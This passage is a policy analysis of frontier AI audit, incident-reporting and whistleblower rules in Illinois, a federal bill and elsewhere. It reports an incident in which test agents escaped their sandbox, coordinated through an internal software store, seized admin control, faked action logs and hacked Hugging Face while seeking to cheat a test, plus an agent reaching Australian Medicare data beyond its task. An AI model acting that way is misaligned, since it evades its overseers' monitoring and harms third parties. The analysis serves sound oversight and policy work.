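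The text favors the narrow reading. In the same subsection, the Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor unredacted versions of materials published under "this Act," so the drafters used both terms within a few lines of each other. Section 10 contains the framework, the yearly review of it, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on misleading statements. Three other duties fall outside the audit:

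- reporting critical safety incidents to the state (Section 15);
- filing a disclosure statement (Section 18);
- protecting safety staff who report problems, including by giving them an anonymous internal channel (Section 20).

Section 17, however, suggests that some legislators thought the Illinois audit covered incident reports. It allows a federal standard to replace the Illinois rules only if that standard requires equivalent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting." But the words "this Section" don't support that reading, and a court would probably give them more weight. Excluding incident reports from the audit makes less practical difference than it seems to, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework. If the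 framework includes a promise to notify the state, the audit covers that promise, though a developer that prefers less scrutiny can omit it.

The federal yearly audit would be narrower still, since it would cover only compliance with the developer's framework. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a federal auditor could ignore a missing or misleading report on a new model. The IVO would have the widest scope and would judge the framework itself, along with the developer's governance, monitoring and response to risks.

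Within these limits, someone has to decide which models, offices and months the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing whatever is easiest to see. A company may have a well-guarded public product but also a research model with broader permissions, or a version with looser safeguards for one customer. An accurate finding about the public product would still mislead readers about the company. Because the Illinois framework also covers internal models, a sensible auditor would begin by asking for a complete list of models and comparing it with records of how the company used its computing power.

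### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits with the same scope can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty."

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
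| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view inside models, sample logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
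| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and to internal messages about safety | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware tests; surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

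The main divide is between AAL-2, where the auditor looks for carelessness and assumes the company is not actively lying, and AAL-3, where the auditor does not assume the company is honest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

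Neither Illinois nor the federal bill sets an assurance level. The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which would be hard to do well at AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. But an auditor could write that part of the report using only policies and an organization chart. An Illinois audit cannot reach AAL-3 as Brundage and colleagues define it, because that level requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

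Cost is a real objection for a small developer, but not for the developers that Illinois covers. However, an AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the largest fine for skipping the first audit. A developer that considered only these two figures would gain nothing by paying for an AAL-2 audit, and would save money by choosing the cheapest audit that covers Section 10.

### Opening the files

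In Illinois the auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The federal bill adds records, personnel and systems, and requires timely access. If an auditor asks to run a query on an unreleased model, a developer in Illinois could argue that a running model is not "material." No one is responsible for settling such a dispute quickly. The state's Attorney General could sue on the ground that the developer never had the required audit performed. Under the federal bill, a developer that denied an IVO access would face the daily fines.

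Without a law, the company sets the terms of the audit. After the Hugging Face breach, METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. An Illinois developer could not limit its auditor to seven questions, because the audit must cover all of Section 10. It could still require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes or copies.

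Developers have reasons for such limits. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation. Brundage and colleagues add that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. To protect such information, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as monitored laptops, secure rooms, and the small "clean teams" that examine a rival's confidential records before a merger. They also want test environments that prevent the auditor from taking the model and the developer from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

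A ban on notes can damage the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their evidence well enough for another auditor to repeat the work, which is impossible from memory. Notes could stay in a locked room at the developer's office where the developer's staff can't access them, but Illinois does not require this. The federal bill comes closer to requiring it for IVOs, which would have to keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years.

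How much access an audit needs depends on what it is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using a small neural network (a "probe") in place of the auditor. They varied the probe's size, to represent different amounts of computing power, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and how much of the audited model it could see. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the numerical scores behind that answer, to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. They ran each combination 64 times.

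In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Unfair treatment shows up in a classifier's answers, so an auditor mostly needs enough answers to measure it.

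In the second task, the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and measured how often the probe would rank a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Seeing the numerical scores behind the answers added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, for a total of about 0.69.

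The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, of 24 to 72 billion parameters, that had been told to deceive. On the same scale, a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98, and adding more layers barely improved the score. But when Goyal and colleagues tested their best-equipped probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

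Goyal and colleagues conclude that a developer could sometimes offer an auditor more data or computing power in place of deeper access. This substitution works for the fairness task, works only partly for the task involving lies, and fails for the task involving a cheating developer. The last task most resembles a compliance audit, where the auditor must judge whether the material the company hands over is genuine. The resemblance is loose, because the classifiers were tiny and none of the tasks involved logs, minutes or interviews. Still, an auditor could cite the experiments to argue that some access to a model's internals can be "reasonably necessary," and a developer could cite them to resist a demand for full access.

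### Sampling records and interviewing staff

A developer makes few major releases a year, so an auditor can check the test results and approvals for every one. Smaller decisions, such as changes to a filter or grants of access to model weights, may number in the thousands, so the auditor has to check a sample.

If a share d of the records is faulty and the auditor draws n of them at random from a large set, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − d)^n. With 5 percent of records faulty, a sample of 30 finds a fault 79 percent of the time, and a sample of 59 finds one 95 percent of the time. Random sampling is much less likely to catch a single serious lapse. If only one of 200 records is faulty, a sample of 30 has a 15 percent chance of including it. The auditor therefore needs to deliberately select the records of the most dangerous decisions and sample the rest at random. The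 formula assumes that the auditor draws the sample from a complete list, and it does not apply if the developer chooses the records.

Auditors can also sample by rerunning some of the developer's own tests. At AAL-2, they would do this to confirm that the company carried out its evaluations as described, and would also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. But Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

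Interviews can reveal what the records leave out, such as a rule that staff ignore. The Illinois law does not mention interviews, but an auditor could hardly judge whether senior safety staff have real authority without talking to them and their subordinates. The federal bill gives auditors access to "personnel." Under either measure, employees may hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak," according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed this account and said the three had broken its rules on access to sensitive information.

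An Illinois auditor cannot promise much protection to a nervous employee. Section 20 protects certain staff who report dangers or violations to the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor as a recipient.

### Drafting the report and answering it

An Illinois report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
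- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have the power to do their jobs;
- the names of the audit team, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
- the method, and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

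The federal yearly audit has the same list, except that it measures compliance with the framework. Neither text defines "substantially" or "material," so an auditor has to decide how many tests a developer can miss and still pass. The list also has no separate heading for records that the developer refused to show. A careful auditor would report refusals under the method. An IVO would have to report them, because its report must describe any material limit on its access and its signer must certify that the report omits nothing material.

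The developer usually sees a draft before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues support this as a way to correct factual errors, but they want the auditor to document the developer's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Illinois has no rule on drafts and requires the developer to publish within 30 days of receiving the report, so a long argument over a draft could delay publication without breaking any deadline.

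Illinois developers also have no duty to reply to the auditor's recommendations or act on them. A developer that stops following its framework is breaking the law whatever the auditor recommends, and the Attorney General can use the report as a starting point for a lawsuit. But if a developer ignores advice to adopt a better procedure, nothing further happens until the next audit.

The federal bill gives very large developers a timetable:

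1. On day 0, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. Within 7 days of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By day 30, the developer reports to the Commerce Department and includes the key findings and the IVO's opinion.

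If both sides use all their time, the opinion arrives on day 21, leaving nine days to prepare the last report. A developer that missed a deadline would face the daily fines. These deadlines apply to plans and opinions, but the bill has no deadline for finishing repairs. A developer could send a weak plan on day 14, receive a negative opinion on day 21, file both on day 30, and still meet every deadline. The department could then order a new assessment of whether the developer had made the corrections, or write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

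The simultaneous delivery on day 0 may matter more than the timetable. In Illinois, the developer receives the report first and decides what to redact before officials see it. Under the federal bill, the government would receive the IVO's full findings, unedited by the developer.

### Publishing the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, an Illinois developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions" on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer writes the summary and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor confirm that the summary is fair, but Illinois does not require this.

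The law allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and explain the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

Illinois officials have no clear right to see that full report. On request, the developer must give them access to the report "with redactions." Section 15 does exempt "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession, along with the auditor's notes and work papers, from public records requests. The exemption would protect a full report that reached the state, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or a court ordered its release in a lawsuit. But it doesn't require anyone to hand one over. Officials who suspect that a redaction hides a violation would have to act on suspicion alone.

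The federal bill on yearly audits has a similar clause on access to a redacted report, but it also requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction in an IVO report as too broad, and the department would have 30 days to review it. The public would see the redacted IVO report but might not learn whether the IVO accepted the developer's plan for corrections, because that opinion goes only to the developer and the department.

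A dispute in October 2026 showed how much these rules matter to developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence." But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. A third person said that what the labs regard as secret can be the same information outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

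Both companies contested parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

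Under the Illinois law, a developer could not withhold approval of an audit report, even one by a new firm, because it has to publish the report within 30 days. But the auditor has no right of its own to publish the report and may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. If the developer blacks out the most damaging page and falsely calls it a trade secret, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows the claim is false, and may be unable to tell anyone.

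## Inspections triggered by incidents and model changes

An audit report goes out of date when the developer trains a new model, or when an incident shows that a safeguard the auditor approved does not work. A triggered inspection lets an outsider look again before the next scheduled inspection. The FRONTIER Act would provide for such inspections. Illinois requires developers to report incidents quickly, but under the text of the bill, an incident report does not trigger an audit.

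### Extra assessments under the federal bill

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department could order an ad hoc assessment of a very large developer "at any time," whatever schedule its IVO follows. The order would have to serve at least one of these purposes:

- to reproduce or validate an earlier assessment's findings;
- to check whether the developer has made the corrections that an IVO recommended;
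- to monitor "significant changes in risk," including after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model, a system or the company's operations.

The first two purposes concern things an IVO has already written about. The last is open-ended, because the department decides what is significant and the bill gives incidents and model changes only as examples. The department could make the developer obtain the assessment or direct a licensed IVO to write one. The wording seems to allow an IVO other than the one the developer chose, which would make sense if the assessment is meant to check the chosen IVO's findings. A developer that refused would face the daily fines. But the department would have no duty to order an assessment, even after reading a report of a serious incident, and the bill sets no date by which an ad hoc assessment must begin or end.

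The IVO, by contrast, would have to send a supplemental report to the department and the developer within seven days of determining that safeguards it once found adequate no longer are, that the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government in response to an earlier assessment is no longer accurate. The developer would then have seven days to reply, and the IVO seven more to judge the reply. The developer would have to file its response, with the IVO's opinion, within 21 days of receiving the report. The department might therefore wait 28 days after the IVO's determination for the developer's plan.

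If the IVO determined that a model's safeguards were so weak that they posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order.

Both deadlines start when the IVO "determines" something, so an IVO that only suspects a problem has no deadline. It still has a reason to hurry, because having reported a problem helps it keep its license if the model later proves unsafe.

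A bigger weakness is that the IVO may not hear about the event. Developers would send their incident reports to the Commerce Department, and neither the bill's reporting section nor its IVO section requires them to send copies to the IVO, which gets records only when it requests them. The public could also be misled, because developers would have to publish regular assessment reports but not supplemental ones. A developer's website could keep showing a favorable assessment that the IVO had withdrawn.

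### What counts as an incident

The Illinois General Assembly gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General must review each developer's report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Neither can order an audit in response to a report. If an incident happens just after one yearly audit, the next could be up to 23 months away.

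The federal deadlines are the same and would apply to every frontier developer, but only very large developers could face an ad hoc assessment. The two texts differ mainly in which events a developer must report.

| Event | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or changing or copying them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
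| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Yes | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if this shows materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Same |

Under the Illinois definition, if a thief copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. California's definition is similar. An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly lists an amendment that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm." San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes the weaker duty to report hacking as one of the law's main problems.

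### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 tested California's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Its agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to cheat on the test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The news site Mission Local also quotes the office as saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." Goyal and colleagues say the breach triggered no mandatory report because California requires one only for a narrow set of events involving death,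 injury or catastrophic risk.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that California's law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Illinois exclusion is narrower, covering only deception in tests the developer designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was a hacking test, and some agents faked parts of the records of their actions, so an Illinois official could argue that a developer must report this. The developer could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its staff, and that the risk of catastrophe had not materially risen.

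The federal bill would make the answer much clearer because it requires companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone is injured. It does not define "loss of control," but a company would struggle to argue that agents hacking another business without permission were under its control.

The federal deadline would still depend on when OpenAI knew enough. The technical report from OpenAI gives these dates:

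- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, who were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- On 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed.
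- Between 11 and 13 July agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 19 July another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to the breach the next day.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

If OpenAI knew enough on 5 July, the federal bill would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in. If it knew enough only on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. The bill would have provided early warning only if someone had treated the July outage as a loss of control.

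An outside assessor could hardly have started work within three days. The benefit would more likely have come inside the company, because someone senior would have had to decide whether to file a report just as the tests were restarting. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

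### What the outside investigators examined

With no law requiring an inspection, OpenAI invited one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how it worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on the staff of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They took no payment. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

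1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because the intended security flaw did not work on their target, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

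The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. It also left out everything before 26 June and after 13 July, although agents had been leaving one another messages since May and went on attacking OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The scope was limited partly because the investigators study how models behave. Six of the seven questions resemble those in a template they had published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. But the scope also left out three topics from that template: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

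The only detailed account of why the tests resumed on 7 July is OpenAI's own. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the outside report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures." A compliance auditor would have started with those failures, since a framework has to cover the response to incidents.

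The investigators could not query the main model, which ran about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July, four days before agreeing to the investigation, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Shutting down a dangerous model is the right first response, but it also removes the best way to find out what the model would do next. A law on triggered inspections could require the developer to keep a secured copy that assessors can test.

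Time and data mattered as much as access. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 records of agents' activity, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice and added 1,196 records of agents that had used the message board. To check that this set was complete, the investigators looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that their records covered well over 95 percent of the message board's activity during the week of the attack. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, so a two-day inspection based on the company's first selection would have been much weaker.

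About 7 percent of the records contained actions that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. After such an incident, an inspector has to check the logs against another source, because the model under investigation may have altered the logs.

The investigators had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them deliberately, but they saw no specific case of lying. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Few outside assessors could afford that much computing, and the federal bill does not specify who would pay for an ad hoc assessment.

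OpenAI had the right to redact information other than the broad scope and terms of the work. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone. The investigators say that, apart from cases they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One removal they note concerned how the company had trained and used the main model.

### The Australian Medicare portal

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident cannot help with a breach the company has not noticed. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI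 bot breaches health system* (2026) reports at least four breaches of Australian government websites, including this one. OpenAI says no private information was compromised.

At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. A 72-hour rule could have shortened only the remaining 10 to 40 days, the exact number depending on when in August the company found out. The Illinois definition would not have covered the breach, because nobody was hurt. Coverage under the federal bill would depend on whether "loss of control" includes an agent that oversteps its limits during an ordinary research task, in this case research into public spending on medicine.

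Australia plans to introduce legislation for a broader rule in 2027. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will require companies to report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents" and will set up a regulator that can evaluate models itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary.

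OpenAI has also asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such a rule would address the weeks when an incident goes undetected, which a reporting deadline does not.

### Choosing the triggers

An incident is one of several events that could justify an extra inspection. Each of the main possible triggers would cause some unnecessary inspections and miss some real problems.

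| Trigger | Reason to inspect then | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Reaches internal models before anyone uses them | Failed or routine runs; at the start there is no model to test | Dangerous abilities that come from later training or added tools |
| Major release | The date is public and the safety review is fresh | Small updates sold under a new name | Models that the company uses only internally |
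| Changed framework | The developer must publish the change and its reasons | Clarifications and improvements | A developer that ignores its framework without changing it |
| Incident | A safeguard may have failed | Minor escapes during tests | Breaches that nobody notices or that the definition excludes |
| Departing safety lead | May point to a dispute that the records omit | Retirement or a better job | Disputes in which the person stays |

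Inspections triggered by a model's release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training probably mattered more than the model's size, so a trigger based on training compute might have used the wrong feature.

A changed framework is the easiest trigger to verify, because Illinois and the federal bill both require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. It would also catch important changes. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. But an Illinois auditor inspecting such a change could do little about it, since the law lets a developer lower its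 own standards as long as it publishes the change.

Staff departures are the weakest reason for a full inspection. Mission Local reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety in September, months after the company's lead safeguards researcher had left. An auditor could learn most of what matters in an afternoon by interviewing the person who left. Auditors could also match their response to the other triggers, reviewing documents when a developer changes its framework and visiting after a loss of control.

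Without such distinctions, inspections would take up much of the year. By Gomez and colleagues' figures, one rapid review per major model would take 20 to 27 weeks a year, not counting inspections triggered by incidents.

### The developers' case against open-ended triggers

The objection developers have raised most openly is cost, though they were discussing safety rules in general. OpenAI said that strengthening its security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." An assessment would cost far less than rebuilding a research network, but it could still delay work if the company had to hold a model back until the assessor finished. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new duties burden smaller companies most and could protect established ones from competition. That argument hardly applies to the ad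 hoc clause, which covers only very large developers.

A stronger objection is that ad hoc assessments are unpredictable. The bill would require a written statement of the facts and reasons before the Secretary of Commerce could make a final finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would require no written reason for an ad hoc assessment, and it would not limit how many the department could order or how long each could last. An administration with a grudge against one company could order assessments of it repeatedly.

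An inspection after every reported incident could also discourage reporting. To avoid inspections, companies might read "reasonable belief" narrowly or leave alerts with junior staff. The federal bill's daily fines for late reports counter this incentive. Illinois has only its flat fine, so automatic audits there could make companies less willing to report, particularly when outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident.

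Inspectors may also arrive while the engineers they need are still containing the damage. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and thanked the staff for making time during "an unusually busy period." Inspectors could reduce the burden on staff by securing the logs and a copy of the model in the first days and interviewing people later.

None of these objections rules out a short list of automatic triggers. US mining law already requires spot inspections after a serious gas explosion. A similar rule for AI could require an assessment after any reported loss of control or theft of weights. The department could keep its power to order other assessments if it had to state in writing what had happened, which questions the assessor should answer and when the work would end. Developers would then know which events lead to an inspection, and the department could no longer ignore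 a reported loss of control, which the July text allows it to do.

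## Protecting employees who report a problem

A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff who handled the alert had information that a yearly audit would not have uncovered in time. Legislators who want such employees to come forward have to decide which employees and which reports to protect, who can receive those reports, how much evidence an employee needs, and what remedies employees can get if their employer punishes them.

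California's SB 53 came first among the American laws and proposals compared here. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had already named whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry more transparent. Illinois's SB 315 follows California's law closely, and so does a Connecticut law whose ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. The two proposals in the U.S. Congress are the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 and H.R.3460), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate, and Section 113 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from June.

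| Text | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, with the state's general labor law | Safety-risk staff; all employees for violations | Catastrophic danger (safety-risk staff only); violations of law | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, some colleagues; for violations, any government agency | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees; state fine up to $10,000 |
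| Illinois SB 315, with the state's Whistleblower Act | Safety-risk staff; all employees and some contractors under the general act | Catastrophic danger; violations; under the general act, any substantial and specific danger | Emergency management agency, Attorney General, federal authority, manager, some colleagues | Reasonable cause; good faith under the general act | Lawsuit, reinstatement, back pay, up to $20,000 extra, legal fees |
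| EU Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, former staff; also relatives and helpers | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channel or public authority; the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds | Compensation and penalties under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations; dangers the company failed to address | Federal officials, Congress, manager, some colleagues | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
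| Great American AI Act, Section 113 (draft) | Same | Federal violations; perhaps dangers | Same | Same | Same |

The table omits New York because its frontier law appears to have no clause on employees. Wilson Sonsini's comparison lists such clauses for Illinois, California and Connecticut but none for New York. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte introduced seven weeks after the June draft, also gives whistleblowers no way to report problems, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

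### Who is protected

The Illinois law protects a "covered employee," which the Illinois General Assembly defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents." Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and happens to notice falsified test results probably does not. It is less clear whether the definition covers the responders who found in July 2026 that someone had taken over OpenAI's internal software store, since they were fixing an outage.

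California uses the same phrase. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that a court could read the phrase to include anyone who works on information security, which would cover a large share of a lab's staff, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risk. The broad reading is somewhat weaker in Illinois, where a theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. California's definition, as the Institute quotes it, includes thefts that cause loss of property.

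How much protection employees lose under the narrow definition depends on the state's general law. They lose a lot in California, where the general labor law protects any employee who reports a violation but not one who reports a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 protects reports of such dangers only when they come from safety-risk staff, so other employees must wait until a law has been broken.

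Illinois already had a better law in the General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which rewrote the state's Whistleblower Act from January 2025. It protects any employee who reports to a government agency or a manager a practice they believe in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety." It has no threshold of 50 deaths and no list of qualifying jobs, and Section 20 of SB 315 expressly leaves it in force. An ordinary engineer in Chicago can therefore report a dangerous model to the state with legal protection that one in San Francisco may not have. New York's general law, as the Institute describes it, also covers contractors and dangers to even a single person, so workers there may be better off than Californians even without an AI clause.

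Contractors are the largest group that both frontier laws leave out. AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and run safety tests. The two federal texts and the EU Directive cover contractors.

Whistleblowers have lost cases before because the law defined too narrowly who was covered. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law also covers contractors' employees.

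AIWI supports the Grassley bill but wants it to go further. Outside evaluators often test a lab's model under an unpaid partnership and may notice that the lab reports results selectively. Because the lab is neither their employer nor their client, the bill would not protect them if they reported this. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

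### Danger or violation

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

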